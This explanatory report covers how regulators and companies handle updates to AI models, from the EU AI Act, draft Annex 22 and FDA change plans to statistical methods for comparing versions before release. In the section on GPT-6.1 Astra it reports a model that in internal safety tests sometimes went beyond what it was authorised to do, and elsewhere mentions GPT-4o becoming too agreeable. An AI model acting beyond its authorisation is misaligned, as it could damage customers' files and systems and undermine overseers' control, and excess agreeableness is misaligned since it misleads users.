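The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies directly in every member state. Its rule on changes covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in gas supply. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

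Medicines factories in the EU follow guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). Regulators want to add an annex on AI but so far have only a draft, *Annex 22*, from the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of medicines inspectorates. The consultation on the draft, which the Commission's page *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* lists as closed, ran from July to October 2025. It drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari. In February 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final text by the end of the year. By June it expected to publish the text in early 2027, according to its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI. Until then the annex is not in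 force, and its wording may change.

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates to road vehicles. It binds manufacturers in places that apply it under a UN agreement on vehicle approval, including the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan. The United States is not part of that agreement, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

### What counts as a change

Draft Annex 22 defines change most broadly. A factory should document and evaluate any change to the model, the system around it, the process in which people use it, or the physical objects it examines. For example, if a camera system checks blister packs for missing tablets, switching to shinier foil counts as a change even if the software stays the same. The factory should also monitor whether the inputs still fall within the range it tested.

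Bhandari's Pharmaceutical Online column describes a change that a client failed to recognise. The client had built an AI tool to classify the seriousness of factory deviations, which are departures from the approved process. It trained the tool on data from a site that made sterile products, but also used it at a packaging site. There, the tool did not find the words it looked for, such as "sterile", and rated every deviation medium or low, including some that should have been high. The quality team approved each rating because each looked reasonable on its own. The pattern appeared only when reviewers compared several months of ratings. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that was not in its training data.

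The FDA's threshold is higher. If a device was cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing product, the manufacturer must make a new submission when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change in intended use. For devices that need full premarket approval, any change that affects safety or effectiveness can require a new submission. The manufacturer records smaller changes in its own quality files. The FDA applies its guidance to models that software retrains automatically, including devices that learn from each hospital's data, as well as to models that people update by hand.

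Under the AI Act, a change to a system is a "substantial modification" only if it meets two conditions. First, the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the original conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Second, the change either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose.

The second condition is hard to apply. Suppose an EU gas supplier builds the gas-leak system from the earlier examples and puts it into service. The system may well be high-risk, and the supplier would then be its provider, the company the Act holds responsible. The AI company redirects an alias, so the supplier's system now runs on a new version. If the old version missed 1 leak in 50 and the new one misses 1 in 20, the change probably affects compliance, because the requirements include an appropriate level of accuracy. But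 the supplier can find out the new miss rate only by testing, so it has to do much of the work of an assessment to learn whether the Act requires one.

Regulation No. 156 avoids some of this difficulty by counting every new software version and any change to configuration settings as an update. By that definition, the server configuration change that put Thai characters into Claude's English answers in August 2025 was an update, although the model's weights stayed the same. For each update, the vehicle manufacturer must determine whether it affects an approved system, changes a value recorded in the approval, or adds or enables a function that the vehicle lacked when it was approved.

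Manufacturers must also be able to identify the software. They can assign an identification number to the software approved under a given regulation, and they must change that number if an update leads to a new or extended approval. A model alias does not indicate when such an update has occurred.

### Who decides whether a change matters

In all of these systems, the company that makes the change makes the first judgement. The FDA recommends that a manufacturer with an authorised plan first check whether the plan includes the change and whether its staff followed the plan's methods. If both are true, the manufacturer documents the change and releases the update. If the plan does not include the change, the manufacturer applies the ordinary rules to decide whether it needs a new submission. If the plan includes the change but staff did not follow the methods, a new submission is likely to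 be needed, because a plan contains only changes that would need one without it.

The FDA strongly encourages manufacturers to ask it about any departure from their plan that they think is too small to matter. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek to seize the product or get a court order against the company. A manufacturer can choose not to make a planned change, or send in a new submission instead of using the plan, without departing from it.

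Under the AI Act, the provider decides whether a modification is substantial. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself. If an independent assessor, called a notified body, has certified the system, the provider must tell the assessor about changes that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose, and the assessor examines them.

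Vehicle regulators are more closely involved. A manufacturer must notify the authority of modifications that affect a vehicle type's technical performance or its documentation under the regulation. The authority can accept that the vehicle still complies or ask for another test report. It also assesses the manufacturer's procedures for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years, after which the manufacturer must qualify again. This is the closest these rules come to requalification, although the authority examines the company's procedures instead of retesting each vehicle.

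The company that first judges whether a change needs a retest also pays for the retest, which creates a conflict of interest. Nuclear plants that examine their own operators have a similar conflict. Under Annex 22, a factory that decides against retesting after a change should fully justify the decision. This partly addresses the conflict, because it makes retesting the safer choice when the evidence for skipping it is weak.

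Some companies review every release, so they do not have to decide first whether a change is significant. This suits software whose developers cannot easily trace the effects of a change. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published its criteria for these reviews in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). For each candidate version of the driving software, its staff judge the risk that would remain if the company deployed it. The criteria include predicted collision risk and performance in collision-avoidance tests. They have no legal force, and Waymo both sets and applies them.

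### What evidence is due

An FDA plan contains a modification protocol, which describes how the manufacturer will manage its data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and deliver the update to users. The protocol also sets the acceptance criteria before the manufacturer makes the change. Test data should represent the patients and places the device is intended for. They should also be independent of the training and tuning data, and should generally come from different sites from those data.

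Draft Annex 22 has a similar list, but it also requires a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. The FDA guidance does not state this in the same way. The factory must therefore know how well its current process works, and Bhandari points out that this means measuring the people who do the job today. When a second version of a model replaces the first, the natural reading is that the first version sets the standard. Approval would then require a claim that the new version is no worse than the old one.

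An overall score can meet that condition while some of the work gets worse. The draft recommends dividing the inputs into subgroups where relevant, and the criteria may differ between them. Suppose two versions of a model each read the same 1,000 reports:

| | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|
| Typed (900) | 890 | 899 |
| Handwritten (100) | 95 | 88 |
| All reports (1,000) | 985 | 987 |

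The new version meets the criterion for the total but fails the one for handwriting. A factory that had set a criterion only for the total would have accepted the new version without noticing that it did worse on handwriting. Under the draft, every subgroup should also be large enough to give adequate statistical confidence. With 100 handwritten reports, a difference of seven could still be partly due to chance.

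Another clause in the draft deals with how often developers reuse their test data. Factories should record which data they have used for testing, when, and how many times. The reason is easy to show with numbers. A model that fails on 1 task in 100 has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. If a developer tried 20 equally poor versions and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

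1 − (1 − 0.049)<sup>20</sup> = 0.63

Versions of one model tested on the same tasks would not be independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a version could still pass by luck. A record of every attempt lets an inspector see how many there were.

The draft also lets factories test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The factory should then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any other manual task. Depending on how critical the process is, someone may have to check every output. Such checks don't always prevent errors, since people were approving every rating at the packaging site in Bhandari's example when the errors occurred.

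The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system is substantially modified. The assessment covers all the high-risk requirements, including risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, but the Act does not specify a number of tests or a confidence level. If a provider repeats its original assessment, the strength of the new evidence could therefore depend on how demanding the original was.

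Vehicle manufacturers must provide evidence about how an update is delivered as well as how it performs. They must keep records of software versions and of the vehicles each update is meant for, and must show that an over-the-air update will not endanger anyone. If installation fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous version or be put in a safe state. Before installation, drivers must get information about the update, including its purpose and any changes to the vehicle's functions. Customers of a commercial AI model have no equivalent right to return to the previous version.

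### Approving changes in advance

Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays from three makes of scanner and expects to add a fourth. Its plan has three parts. The description of modifications covers the new scanner. The modification protocol requires a test on 500 X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data. The software must correctly classify at least 92 per cent of the X-rays with fractures. The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks, and how the company will limit the risks.

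If the retrained software reaches 93 per cent, the company can release it without writing to the FDA first. At 91 per cent, the company cannot release it under the plan, and lowering the bar to 90 would depart from the plan. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses in its summary of the August 2025 guidance that the company must carry out each change exactly as the plan prescribes.

Congress requires the device to be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company cannot win authorisation for software that misses too many fractures by promising to retrain it later. The FDA must also be satisfied with the device and each change in the plan. For a device that needs premarket approval, the FDA must reject the plan if the manufacturer's quality system falls short. The agency can also require the manufacturer to notify it if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

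Another part of the statute prevents a gradual decline in performance over many updates. Most devices get clearance by comparison with an existing one, called the predicate. If a regulator accepted any new device whose accuracy was no more than half a percentage point below its predicate's, ten successive versions could each pass while accuracy fell from 95 to 90 per cent. Under the U.S. Code, a company can use as the predicate only the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes made under its plan. According to the FDA, a changed version becomes eligible once the agency has cleared it in a later submission. A business that compares each model version only with the last one it used has no such protection, and accuracy could fall slightly with each update.

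The FDA also recommends that the labelling mention the manufacturer's plan for changes and warn users that updates may alter the device's performance, inputs or use. When the manufacturer makes changes, it should describe them, summarise the device's current performance and explain how it will inform users, for example through a version history.

The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification has a similar effect. If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the original assessment do not count as substantial. But this approval can be much weaker than the FDA's, because a provider that assesses its own system also approves its own list of planned changes, and no regulator has to see the list before the product goes on sale.

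Under Regulation No. 156, the authority approves the procedures that the manufacturer will use for all changes, but does not approve particular changes in advance. Draft Annex 22 has no equivalent of an FDA plan. In critical uses, it would exclude models that learn during use, which are the systems that most need such a plan. It would also exclude models that can give different outputs for identical inputs, and it names generative AI and large language models among those excluded. Factories could use them in work with no direct impact on patients, product quality or data if qualified people take responsibility for the outputs.

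That exclusion is under review. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert advice on whether safeguards could make generative AI acceptable, after the consultation suggested some support for it. The questions on EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* workshop page include how to validate adaptive models, how to keep safeguards effective when the underlying model changes, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of safeguards and human oversight.

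Advance approval works best when a developer can specify what will change, such as adding a scanner. Replacing one language model with its successor can change answers to thousands of unrelated questions, as the studies of negative flips found. A device maker could write a protocol for such a replacement, with a fixed test and pass mark, but the FDA would have to judge the plan knowing nothing about the new model except that it must pass. A thorough test might persuade the agency to approve the plan for a narrow device, but approval seems harder to justify for a general medical assistant.

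### What triggers a new evaluation of a general-purpose model

Models such as Claude and GPT have no single intended use, so the rules for them depend on capability and risk. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for these models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter covers the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk.

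Signatories agree to run quick evaluations at trigger points they set themselves, which may depend on time, the computing power used in training, the stage of development or the number of users. They must also update a model's risk report when they have reason to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. Companies must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The code thus requires updates both after certain events and on a schedule, as the rules for reactor operators do.

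Developers can do less work if they show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. This comparison is about danger, so part of the test is whether the new model scores no higher than the old one on benchmarks of relevant capabilities, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. The gas supplier, however, needs to know that the new version recognises leaks at least as well as the old one. A version that is slightly less capable overall could qualify as similarly safe and still miss more leaks.

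The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat further training by the same developer after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A single model in the legal sense can therefore go through many versions, each with its own weights and error rate.

The developers' own safety frameworks concentrate on severe harm too. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI evaluates any new or updated system that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address. This covers updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. These conditions may change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI intended to rewrite its safety rules.

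Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set a goal of evaluating models again after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The February 2025 version dropped those figures. The company said instead that it would evaluate its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that showed an exceptional increase in capability.

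Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 also set numerical thresholds, calling for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a complete rewrite based on safety roadmaps and published risk reports.

A fixed trigger is easy for outsiders to check but may miss important changes. For example, a small amount of retraining made GPT-4o too agreeable, and no trigger based on a multiple of computing power would have caught the change. A trigger based on "significant" change can cover such cases, but the developer decides what is significant. None of these frameworks commits a developer to measure the error rate on a customer's maintenance reports, and it would be unreasonable to expect that of a company with millions of customers.

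### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal testing can stop a release even when no law requires it. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal safety tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had begun rolling out its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

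Tests of GPT-6.1 found a problem serious enough to withhold the model, although its version number might have led a customer to expect a small, safe improvement. This supports the earlier evidence that version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. However, failing a safety test does not by itself show that GPT-6.1 was worse than GPT-6. A new version can improve on the old one and still fall short of a fixed standard, and the old version might fail the same test.

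Customers were fortunate that OpenAI's test found the fault before they did, because a model with access to company files or software could have done damage in their own systems. But they relied entirely on OpenAI to run the test, take the result seriously and accept a delay. OpenAI could also set its own pass mark, whereas the device maker in the X-ray example has to meet one that the FDA reviewed in advance.

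### Businesses that build on someone else's model

Device makers, medicines factories and gas suppliers are responsible for their products even if another company supplies the model. The rules assume that these companies know when their products have changed. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, treats "instability under change" as one of six kinds of risk in such products. Updates to the model, its instructions or its documents can alter how the product behaves with no visible change in the product's own code. Zhou also says that a large enough change in behaviour may call for a new assessment or even a report to the regulator.

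A business that specifies a dated snapshot of a model usually gets some notice of a new version. A business that uses an alias may find out only after the switch. Either may never learn about changes to the serving software.

Draft Annex 22 would place much of the burden on the user of the model. Under the draft, a factory should review the documentation for training, validation and testing even if a supplier did the work, and should have effective measures to detect unauthorised changes. A factory that hosts its own fixed model can compare the file with the one it tested. If it calls a model over the internet, it has to rely on outside checks such as border-input tests, which would catch only some changes. EMA asked its experts how manufacturers can keep track of suppliers' changes, and audit them independently, when AI is provided through the cloud. The final annex will need to answer that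 question if it allows language models.

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date and make it available to companies that build on them. Signatories of the EU code normally answer requests for further information within 14 days. The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. A company could use that agreement to require notice of changes, a period in which both versions remain available, and a record of the exact version that handled each request. A small gas supplier probably could not get such terms from a leading AI developer. A company that uses AI to sort maintenance reports outside any regulated use can rely only on the contract it negotiates.

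When notice comes late, the maintenance company must also decide whether to recheck past work. It processes 10,000 reports a month, so if it learns of a change six weeks later, a version it has not tested will already have handled about 15,000 reports.

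## How to test a new version before relying on it

The maintenance company needs a routine that works whether the provider gives three months' notice of an update or none. Engineers call this revalidation, which means that after something in a system changes, the company repeats some or all of the tests that justified using it. The company records the system's configuration, notices a change, works out what kind of change it is, chooses tests, compares the old and new versions, releases the new one in stages and makes sure it can return to the old one. Most companies cannot afford to do all of this thoroughly for every change, so they have to decide where to economise.

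### Recording the configuration

Engineers can compare two systems only if they know what each one consisted of. For a deployed model, they need to record the model's identifier, the instructions, the temperature, the tools, the search method and the documents it searches, any stored memory, and the code that reads the model's output. Chishti and colleagues also log the time of each test, because one model name may cover several versions. Commey recorded the model files, numerical precision, operating system and type of computer for tests on a single desktop machine, but still warns that another build of the serving software could change the results. A customer of a hosted model can record much less.

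The company should also choose its test reports and save the old version's answers to them before the provider withdraws that version, because the best comparison needs both versions' results on the same tasks. Running the old version several times on each report costs little and shows how much its answers vary by chance.

### Deciding what kind of change it is

The company makes some changes itself and learns of others from the provider's notices or outside checks such as border inputs. Zhou recommends rerunning tests after a new model version, a change to the instructions or to how the system ranks documents, or a major update to the documents. Zhou would match the amount of testing to the change, with full tests for a new provider and a selected subset for a minor rewording of the instructions.

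However, a large gain on one task can accompany a loss on another. The generic rules that damaged citations in Commey's test also raised the same model's data extraction score from 4 to 22 out of 30 cases, so an engineer who tested only extraction would have missed the damage. An edit to shared instructions therefore needs tests on every task that uses them.

Updates to a search system cause similar losses. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) tested replacing BM25, an old method that ranks passages by the words they share with a question, with three newer methods that use neural networks. A search succeeded if at least one relevant passage appeared in the top results. On 3,452 questions about Wikipedia, one replacement raised the number of successes in the top ten results from 1,600 to 2,959 but lost 63 of BM25's successes. The three replacements lost between 63 and 97, while small adjustments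 to BM25's own settings lost 20 and 23. When only the top result counted, the replacements lost between 8.6 and 37.5 per cent of BM25's successes, depending on the method and the collection of questions. Irankhah and Arif did not test an update in which the documents change and the search method stays the same, which is probably the most common kind.

A change in serving software can lower accuracy too. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), reducing the numerical precision of some calculations in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy across several benchmarks by 0.79 percentage points. The same fall would more than triple the errors of a system that is right 99.7 per cent of the time.

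Minor updates need as much testing as major ones. Sheng and Lu found that the three updates they call minor lost 18 per cent of the old versions' correct answers, and the two that crossed a generation lost 13 per cent, though the models also differed in other ways.

The company can measure the change instead. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a drift statistic for consecutive versions:

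*D* = share of requests for which the two versions choose different outcomes

An outcome is a type of decision, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. In the earlier comparison of two versions on 2,000 maintenance reports, 80 decisions changed, so *D* is 0.04. Engineers can calculate *D* without knowing which decisions were right. They also need to run the old version twice on the same reports, because if its decisions differ between runs on 1 per cent of them, some of the 4 per cent difference between versions is due to chance.

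Abbas and colleagues point out that *D* misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. If both versions flag a leak but the new one gives the wrong address, *D* doesn't change. A low *D* can also hide serious harm. With a *D* of 0.002, the versions disagree on only 20 of 10,000 reports, but if 100 of the 10,000 describe gas leaks, all 20 disagreements could be about leaks.

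The table lists the suggested amount of testing for each kind of change. The regression suite in the table is a stored set of tasks that the company reruns after every change.

| Change | Suggested testing | Published evidence of harm | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Whole regression suite, several runs per task | Commey: citation score fell from 26 to 9 of 30 | Whether larger models react as strongly |
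| Retrieval update | Search tests on stored questions, then the regression suite | Irankhah and Arif: up to 37.5% of first-place successes lost with a new search method | All of it, when only the documents change |
| Serving change | Frequent cheap checks, then a paired comparison after an alarm | Kübler and colleagues: accuracy fell 0.79 points at lower precision | How often commercial services lose this much |
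| Minor version | Regression suite, paired comparison, parallel run, staged release | Sheng and Lu: 18% of old successes lost in small models | Whether a low *D* justifies less |
| New generation | The same, plus adapted instructions, new tests for severe failures and practice for reviewers | Sheng and Lu: 13% of old successes lost in small models | The extra tests |

The research in the third column shows that each kind of change can break tasks that used to work. Every entry in the second column is a judgement, because none of this research compared different amounts of testing and counted the failures that got through. Zhou says the framework for regulated software has not been trialled across several organisations either.

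### Regression suites and production contracts

Zhou proposes freezing a small regression suite made up of the system's most important tasks and its known failures. Engineers rerun it after each change and check for broken requirements, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, rather than for identical text. When testers find a new way to make the system misbehave, they add it to the suite.

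Commey recommends 50 to 200 test cases, few enough to run on every change. A suite of 100 has an 87 per cent chance of catching a fault that affects 1 task in 50, but only a 10 per cent chance of catching one that affects 1 in 1,000. It will therefore usually catch frequent formatting errors in a new version's output but miss a rare misreading.

Chishti and colleagues add production contracts, which are measurable rules for each category of risk, and a gate that blocks any update that breaks a rule. Their example contract for a programming assistant requires a pass rate above 95 per cent on database code, correct formatting in every structured output, and no security violations. Separate rules for each category prevent a gain in one from hiding a loss in another.

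However, the reliability of each rule depends on the number of tests. A version that passes 25 tests without a security violation could still have a true violation rate of 11 per cent. With 100 database tests, the 95 per cent rule would block a version whose true pass rate is 97 per cent about 18 times in 100, and accept one whose true pass rate is 92 per cent about 9 times in 100. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. They also have no established way to decide how many runs are enough or whether a suite covers the behaviour that matters.

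A frozen suite also becomes less representative as the work changes. A suite built before the company took over the depot with handwritten reports will keep giving a reassuring score based only on typed ones. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend testing each update on a persistent set and on a fresh one. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) treats an enlarged test set as a new target, starts collecting evidence again and divides the permitted chance of error between the versions of the set. A company that allows a 5 per cent total chance of error might allot 2.5 per cent to the first set and 1.25 per cent to the next, so each new set needs stronger evidence than the one before.

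The choice of cases can also favour one version. The old version got 1,800 of the 2,000 reports right. On a suite made only of those, it would score 100 per cent and the new version 98.3, although the new version is better overall. A suite made only of the old version's 200 failures would make the new version look far better than it is. Most of the suite should therefore be a random sample of real work, with the special cases scored separately.

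Instructions that engineers have adjusted for years to suit the old version put the new one at a similar disadvantage. For a fairer test, engineers can adapt the instructions to the new version using one set of reports, then compare the two versions on another set that nobody has used for tuning. Reviewers also adapt to the old version and may miss the new one's unfamiliar mistakes. The company could show them examples of those mistakes before the switch, as a plant trains its crews on a new control panel before they use it.

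### Comparing versions on the same tasks

In the 2,000-report comparison, accuracy rose from 90 to 91 per cent, with 50 reports gained and 30 lost. An analyst who treats the two accuracies as results from separate samples divides the difference by its standard error:

0.01 / √(0.90 × 0.10 / 2,000 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 2,000) = 0.01 / 0.0093 = 1.08

If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur 28 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.28), so the improvement may well be due to chance.

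That calculation is wrong here, because both versions worked on the same reports. If the sample happened to contain many difficult ones, both scores fell together. Quinn McNemar, an American statistician, published a test for this situation in 1947. It ignores the 1,920 reports on which both versions were right or both were wrong, since these don't help to show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 80 reports would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like 80 tosses of a coin. The test statistic is

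(50 − 30)<sup>2</sup> / (50 + 30) = 5

and a split at least this uneven happens by chance about 3 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.03). The same data now support a real improvement. Kübler and colleagues calculate that treating the accuracies as independent typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 when a model's serving changes. The factor here is 2.1.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of the test because they only want to know whether a model has got worse. Failing to find harm doesn't show that there is none. Suppose a company tries both versions on 200 reports, and the new one corrects 3 of the old one's errors but makes 5 new ones. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the new version's true accuracy could be nearly 4 points lower. The company should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, then check that the whole range of plausible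 results is better than that. In the 2,000-report comparison, the range is a gain of 0.1 to 1.9 points. If 4 per cent of results change, a company needs about 2,500 reports for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point drop.

Only tasks whose results change affect the test, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing tasks whose results are unlikely to change. They cut MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, by almost half and kept most of the tasks whose results changed. This method suits small changes to serving software but is riskier for a new version, because Sheng and Lu found that a model's confidence often failed to predict which results would change, especially in programming. The shortened test also no longer measures the system's error rate on real work.

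### Severe failures

McNemar's test counts every report equally. If all 50 gains are unnecessary trips that engineers no longer make, and 4 of the 30 losses are gas leaks that the new version misses, the average improvement is still statistically significant, but few managers would accept missing those leaks to avoid the trips.

Running the same test on leaks alone doesn't solve the problem. Four new misses and no new catches give a *p* of 0.125, and it would take six new misses with no new catches to bring *p* below 0.05. For failures this serious, engineers should investigate each new miss and hold the release until they understand it, whatever the *p*-value.

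To build this into the decision, Abbas and colleagues separate failures that can reasonably be priced, such as a wasted trip, from failures that people can only rank by severity. The company adds up the cost of the priced failures and weighs it against the system's benefits. For each type of severe failure, it sets a maximum probability, called a budget, which it must not exceed, however much it would save elsewhere. The budgets should also hold for each group of people affected, since a system can meet them on average while one depot's customers face a much higher risk.

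Someone still has to set the budgets, and Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that an operator benefits from loose ones. They want regulators, independent reviewers or the people at risk to have a say, and they want the operator to publish its reasons.

### What a strong claim costs

To be 95 per cent confident that a new version's probability of failure on demand is below 0.001, without relying on the old version's record, a company needs to see it complete about 3,000 tasks without a failure. With six updates a year, that is 18,000 tasks. If an engineer takes two minutes to check each decision, checking takes 600 hours a year, about a third of one person's working time.

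In practice, testing takes more tasks than this, because good versions often fail the test. A version with a true pfd of 0.0005, twice as good as the target, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. After one failure, the company needs about 4,700 tasks in all, with no second failure, to reach the same confidence. To be 95 per cent confident that all six of the year's versions met the target, it needs about 4,800 failure-free tasks for each, or nearly 29,000 a year.

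Most of this cost is engineers' time, since running a model is comparatively cheap. If the company stores 3,000 reports with their correct answers, it can test every new version on them without checking each decision again. The stored set becomes less useful as engineers tune the instructions to it, so it works best when the people who write the instructions can't see it and the company regularly replaces part of it.

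### Sequential tests

In a sequential test, engineers check results one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is clear. This quickly removes bad versions. A version with a pfd of 0.01 has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in its first 300 tasks, so the company would rarely need to check all 3,000. The method doesn't shorten the test for a good version, which still has to complete every task.

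Sequential tests reduce the amount of testing more when the question is whether one version beats another, but engineers can't simply repeat an ordinary test as results arrive. If they check ten times at equal intervals and stop at the first *p* below 0.05, the chance of a false finding rises from 5 to about 19 per cent.

A method based on betting avoids this. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the new version is better than the old one. Each time a report changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong, the gambler stakes a quarter of the money on the change being from wrong to right. If the new version is no better, the gambler can't expect to profit and has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20. The company can therefore stop testing and accept the improvement as soon as the total reaches £20.

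The freedom to stop at any time has a price. After 50 gains and 30 losses the gambler has

1.25<sup>50</sup> × 0.75<sup>30</sup> = £12.50

so the evidence that gave a significant result in McNemar's test isn't yet enough. But if gains outnumber losses by three to one and the gambler stakes half the money each time, 18 gains and 6 losses bring the total to £23. At the same rate of change, that would take about 600 reports instead of 2,000. A second gambler, betting on losses, would stop the test equally quickly if the new version were worse.

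Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use four such bets at once to decide whether an update is better, worse or within a tolerance the developer has set. When both versions give the same final answer, it doesn't need checking, because it can't affect the difference between them. For a decision with two options, such as urgent or routine, engineers would check only the 80 of 2,000 reports on which the versions disagree. They would then learn which version is better, but not how often both are wrong.

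Their method also uses another language model as a judge, which predicts which version is right and helps choose the reports that people check. In simulations and on two sets of real data, it needed fewer human checks than the alternatives. A standard approach, which concentrates on cases where the judge is unsure, needed more checks as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3 to 99.9 per cent. Because this approach rarely checks confident judgements, it has to allow for one of them being badly wrong. A company that uses a model as a judge should therefore keep checking some of the cases where the judge is confident.

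Sequential tests depend on the system staying the same throughout. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that a decision to stop may be invalid if the model drifts during the test or if earlier results influence the choice of later tasks. Zhou and colleagues' method uses earlier results to choose later tasks, but it corrects for this by weighting each result. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that the stopping point varies from run to run, which makes results harder to reproduce.

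### Sampling by severity

A random sample of 3,000 reports would include only about 30 gas leaks, too few to estimate reliably how often the model misses them. The company could instead collect 299 leak reports and test the new version on them. If it misses none, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 leak in 100. Since leaks make up 1 per cent of reports, that is fewer than 1 missed leak in 10,000 reports. Testing another 299 routine reports without a false alarm would give the same confidence that the model raises false alarms on fewer than 1 routine report in 100.

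The total is about 600 checks, a fifth of the 3,000 in the random test. The result is a different claim from a pfd of 0.001 because it allows far more false alarms, but the engineers have devoted half their effort to the failure that could kill someone.

At 10,000 reports a month, three months of records contain about 300 leaks. The test needs to include leaks that the old version missed and someone discovered later. If the company collects only the leaks that the old version flagged, it will test the new version only on cases that were easy for the old one.

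### Running the new version unseen

Zhou recommends shadow deployment for high-risk uses. The new version processes the same live requests as the existing system, and the company records its outputs but doesn't act on them. These requests are current and come in their real proportions, which may not be true of a stored test suite.

A parallel run also makes the old version's record more useful. The two versions' error rates have a simple relationship:

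new pfd = old pfd + share of tasks lost − share of tasks gained

The new version's pfd therefore can't exceed the old one's by more than the share of tasks lost. In the gas-leak example, 4,602 failure-free decisions gave 99 per cent confidence that the old pfd was at most 0.001. If the new version runs in the background on 3,000 fresh reports, and engineers check every disagreement and find no losses, they can be 95 per cent confident that the share of tasks lost is below 0.001. The 1 per cent and 5 per cent doubts add up to at most 6 per cent, so the engineers can be at least 94 per cent confident that the new pfd is below 0.002. Because they check only the disagreements, they may have to check only a handful of reports.

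With 30,000 reports and no losses, the limit would fall to 0.0011. The method works only if the old record still applies to today's reports, which it won't if it came from the wrong kind of work. The company has to pay for two models during the run. A parallel run is less informative for systems that hold conversations or take actions, because nobody sees how a customer would have answered the new version or what its actions would have caused.

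### Releasing in stages and keeping a way back

After the parallel run, the company can give the new version a small share of real work. Zhou calls for limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. In the earlier example, the replacement raised a month's errors from 100 to 500. If it had handled only 500 of the 10,000 reports, the total would have been about 120 errors.

A stopping rule for those 500 reports might be to stop at 12 errors. A version as good as the old one would reach 12 by chance only about once in 200 trials, while a version that fails on 5 per cent would almost certainly reach it, usually about halfway through. For missed leaks, the rule could be to stop at a single case. These rules help only with failures that are discovered quickly. If nobody discovers a missed leak for a month, a one-week stage won't reveal it, so reviewers should check a sample of the reports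 that the new version left alone. Small releases can also miss faults that affect few requests, as Anthropic's did in 2025.

If something goes wrong, the company needs to restore the whole old configuration. If engineers have rewritten the instructions for the new version, changing only the model's name back would leave the old model running with instructions that nobody tested on it. The company also has to use the version recorded with each decision to find the work that the new version has already done. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the company may have to switch to another supplier's model, which it should test in advance, or have people read the reports themselves.

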